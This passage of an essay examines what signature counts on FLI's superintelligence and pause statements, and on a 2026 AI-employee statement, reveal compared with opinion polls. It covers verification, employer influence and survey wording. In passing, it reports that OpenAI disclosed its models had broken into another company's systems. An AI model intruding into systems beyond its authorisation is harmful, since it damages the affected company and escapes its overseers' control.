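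Sixty-four per cent chose one of the two cautious answers. Thirty per cent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about 34 per cent would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. Another 16 per cent gave answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, and 16 per cent accepted development on present terms. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible", which the institute describes as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

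Max Tegmark went further in the launch release, where Hardin quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, which counts the undecided, the ambiguous and the roughly 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business processes as opponents of a race. The 64 per cent is the better figure for opposition.

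Of the same respondents, 64 per cent favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, a proposal close to the pause letter's demand. A pause and a conditional ban on superhuman AI therefore had the same support within one sample, while FLI's signature totals for the two differ by a factor of two to four. However, the letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and the poll asked about one with no fixed end. Respondents could also support several proposals at once. Among those who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was the most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

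Polls by other organisations suggest that, well before the statement, a majority already wanted to slow AI down. In August 2023 Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* reported that 72 per cent of 1,000 registered American voters wanted slower development and 8 per cent faster. Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) names the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, as the sponsor and YouGov as the pollster. A sponsor that campaigns on an issue may choose the wording of the questions, even when a reputable firm conducts the poll.

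On 14 April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter came out, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about pausing some AI research, in a partial repeat of an earlier YouGov poll. Support was slightly lower than in the YouGov poll, which Rethink Priorities attributed to its more neutral framing. It also estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, although 70 per cent wanted a regulator like the one for food and drugs. People can favour regulating AI but seldom think about it, and such people rarely look for a petition to sign.

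An earlier survey about superintelligence gave almost the same result as FLI's. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 63 per cent agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent didn't know. The two questions are worded differently, so they can't prove that opinion didn't change, but they give no sign of the doubling or quadrupling of support that somebody might infer from the signature totals.

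Later polls show how much the results depend on the choices people are offered. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or a hands-off approach. That fits FLI's result that only 30 per cent of its sample wanted superhuman AI never to be built. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), which had no campaign group behind it, found that American adults hold mixed views of the technology. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) had listed 45 high-quality surveys by January 2024 and noted that their methods and questions vary, so campaigners can usually find one that supports their position.

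FLI's poll found that 64 per cent of American adults share the view, or about 166 million of roughly 260 million people. Even if every one of the 134,015 signatures had come from an American, fewer than one in a thousand of those people would have signed. A campaign could therefore double the total by getting more people who already agree to sign, without changing anyone's opinion.

### A workforce that can be counted

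Anybody in the world could sign FLI's texts, so their totals can't be expressed as a meaningful share of the people eligible to sign. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of AI companies published in July 2026, does not have this problem. Only people who work for the companies building the most advanced systems could sign it, and those companies know how many people they employ.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

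*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list, has 1,134 signers on 28 July, the day of publication. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google, 62 for Meta and 18 for other companies. The statement's own site showed 1,171 soon afterwards, and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted 1,324.

Converting these counts to shares requires a headcount. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees that month, an invented number, its 533 signers would be about 11 per cent of them. Google's share depends on whom one counts. The company has well over 100,000 employees, so its 191 signers are a tiny share of the whole but might be a noticeable share of its AI researchers. Not all the signers were researchers, however. They included a recruiter at Anthropic, a content producer at Meta and an account executive who sells to the public sector.

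The list gives each signer's employer but no evidence of it, and does not explain how the organisers confirmed it. They could have asked for a reply from a work email address, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023. Colleagues provide a second check on the 867 people who gave their names, because somebody at OpenAI, for example, would soon notice a stranger listed as a co-worker. The other 267, nearly a quarter of the total, appear as "Anonymous" with the name of a company, so readers have only the organisers' word for where they work.

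Even an exact count of signatures would not be a clean measure of opinion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that the company publicly backed the statement. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. Signing is easier when one's employer approves, which may partly explain why Anthropic had almost nine times as many signers as Meta. The organisers also published the statement a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, when the subject was drawing wide attention.

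The wording also broadened the range of signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi admired how the drafters had asked for preparations instead of a slowdown and left out the full extent of the danger, so that people who disagree about both could sign. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed nine months after calling the superintelligence statement silly. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred planning to panicking.

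### What names can do without measuring the public

The Future of Life Institute's list is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, a purpose that much of this criticism misses. The institute does not claim on the sign-up site to measure public opinion. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, likewise signed the employees' statement to help establish common knowledge of the possible need for coordination.

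Named signers can reassure people who share their concerns, even without a total. Geoffrey Hinton's name reassures a young researcher worried about superintelligence just as much whether 30,000 or 130,000 strangers signed below him. Polls do this less well, because someone who reads that 64 per cent of adults agree with her still doesn't know whether her head of department does. A scientist who signs publicly also accepts that colleagues, employers and funders may see it, a risk that anonymous poll respondents don't take.

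The totals are also useful as a minimum. If FLI's checks work tolerably well, tens of thousands of people cared enough about superintelligence to enter their names on a form. A poll can't establish that, since many of the people in its 64 per cent may never have thought about the question before. The UK Parliament uses signature counts in a similar way. A petition with 100,000 signatures, a fraction of one per cent of the population, may get a debate because enough people want the subject discussed.

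The argument fails when campaigners treat a count of public signatures as a count of experts, or as evidence that opinion has changed. Sentience Institute, a research group that runs its own surveys on AI, wrote that "over 33,700 experts" had signed the pause letter. Anyone could sign FLI's form, and nobody has counted the experts among the signers. The Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter that the breadth of the superintelligence statement's signers shows that opinions are changing, and that FLI's poll confirms it. A single poll can't confirm a change, and the earlier survey on superintelligence gives little reason to think opinion changed much.

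### What a fair comparison would need

FLI could most easily start by publishing dated figures from its own records. For each text, it would report how many unique visitors reached the sign-up page, how many submitted the form, how many opened the confirmation link and how many entries staff removed. Outsiders could then compare the share of visitors who signed, which is a much better measure of support than the total. They would have to compare the same period after each launch, such as the first ninety days, and allow for the weeks when FLI was not displaying new names. Ekō would need to supply the same figures for its own form.

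The two pages would still have drawn different visitors. Someone who follows a link from an AI researcher's post is more likely to sign than someone who follows one from a story about Prince Harry, so FLI would have to break the figures down by where visitors came from. It could also compare the email addresses on its two lists and publish how many people signed both. If most of the pause letter's signers also signed the 2025 statement, the difference in totals would come mainly from new signers. If few did, many of the earlier signers may not have heard of the statement.

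Measuring support directly would require a new survey. An independent pollster could divide a random sample in two, show one half the pause letter's request and the other half the statement's sentence, and ask both whether they agree and whether they would sign. With 2,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points, small enough to tell whether one text was clearly more popular. The pollster would have to use FLI's exact words without a preamble, and repeat the survey in other countries, because the signers come from all over the world.
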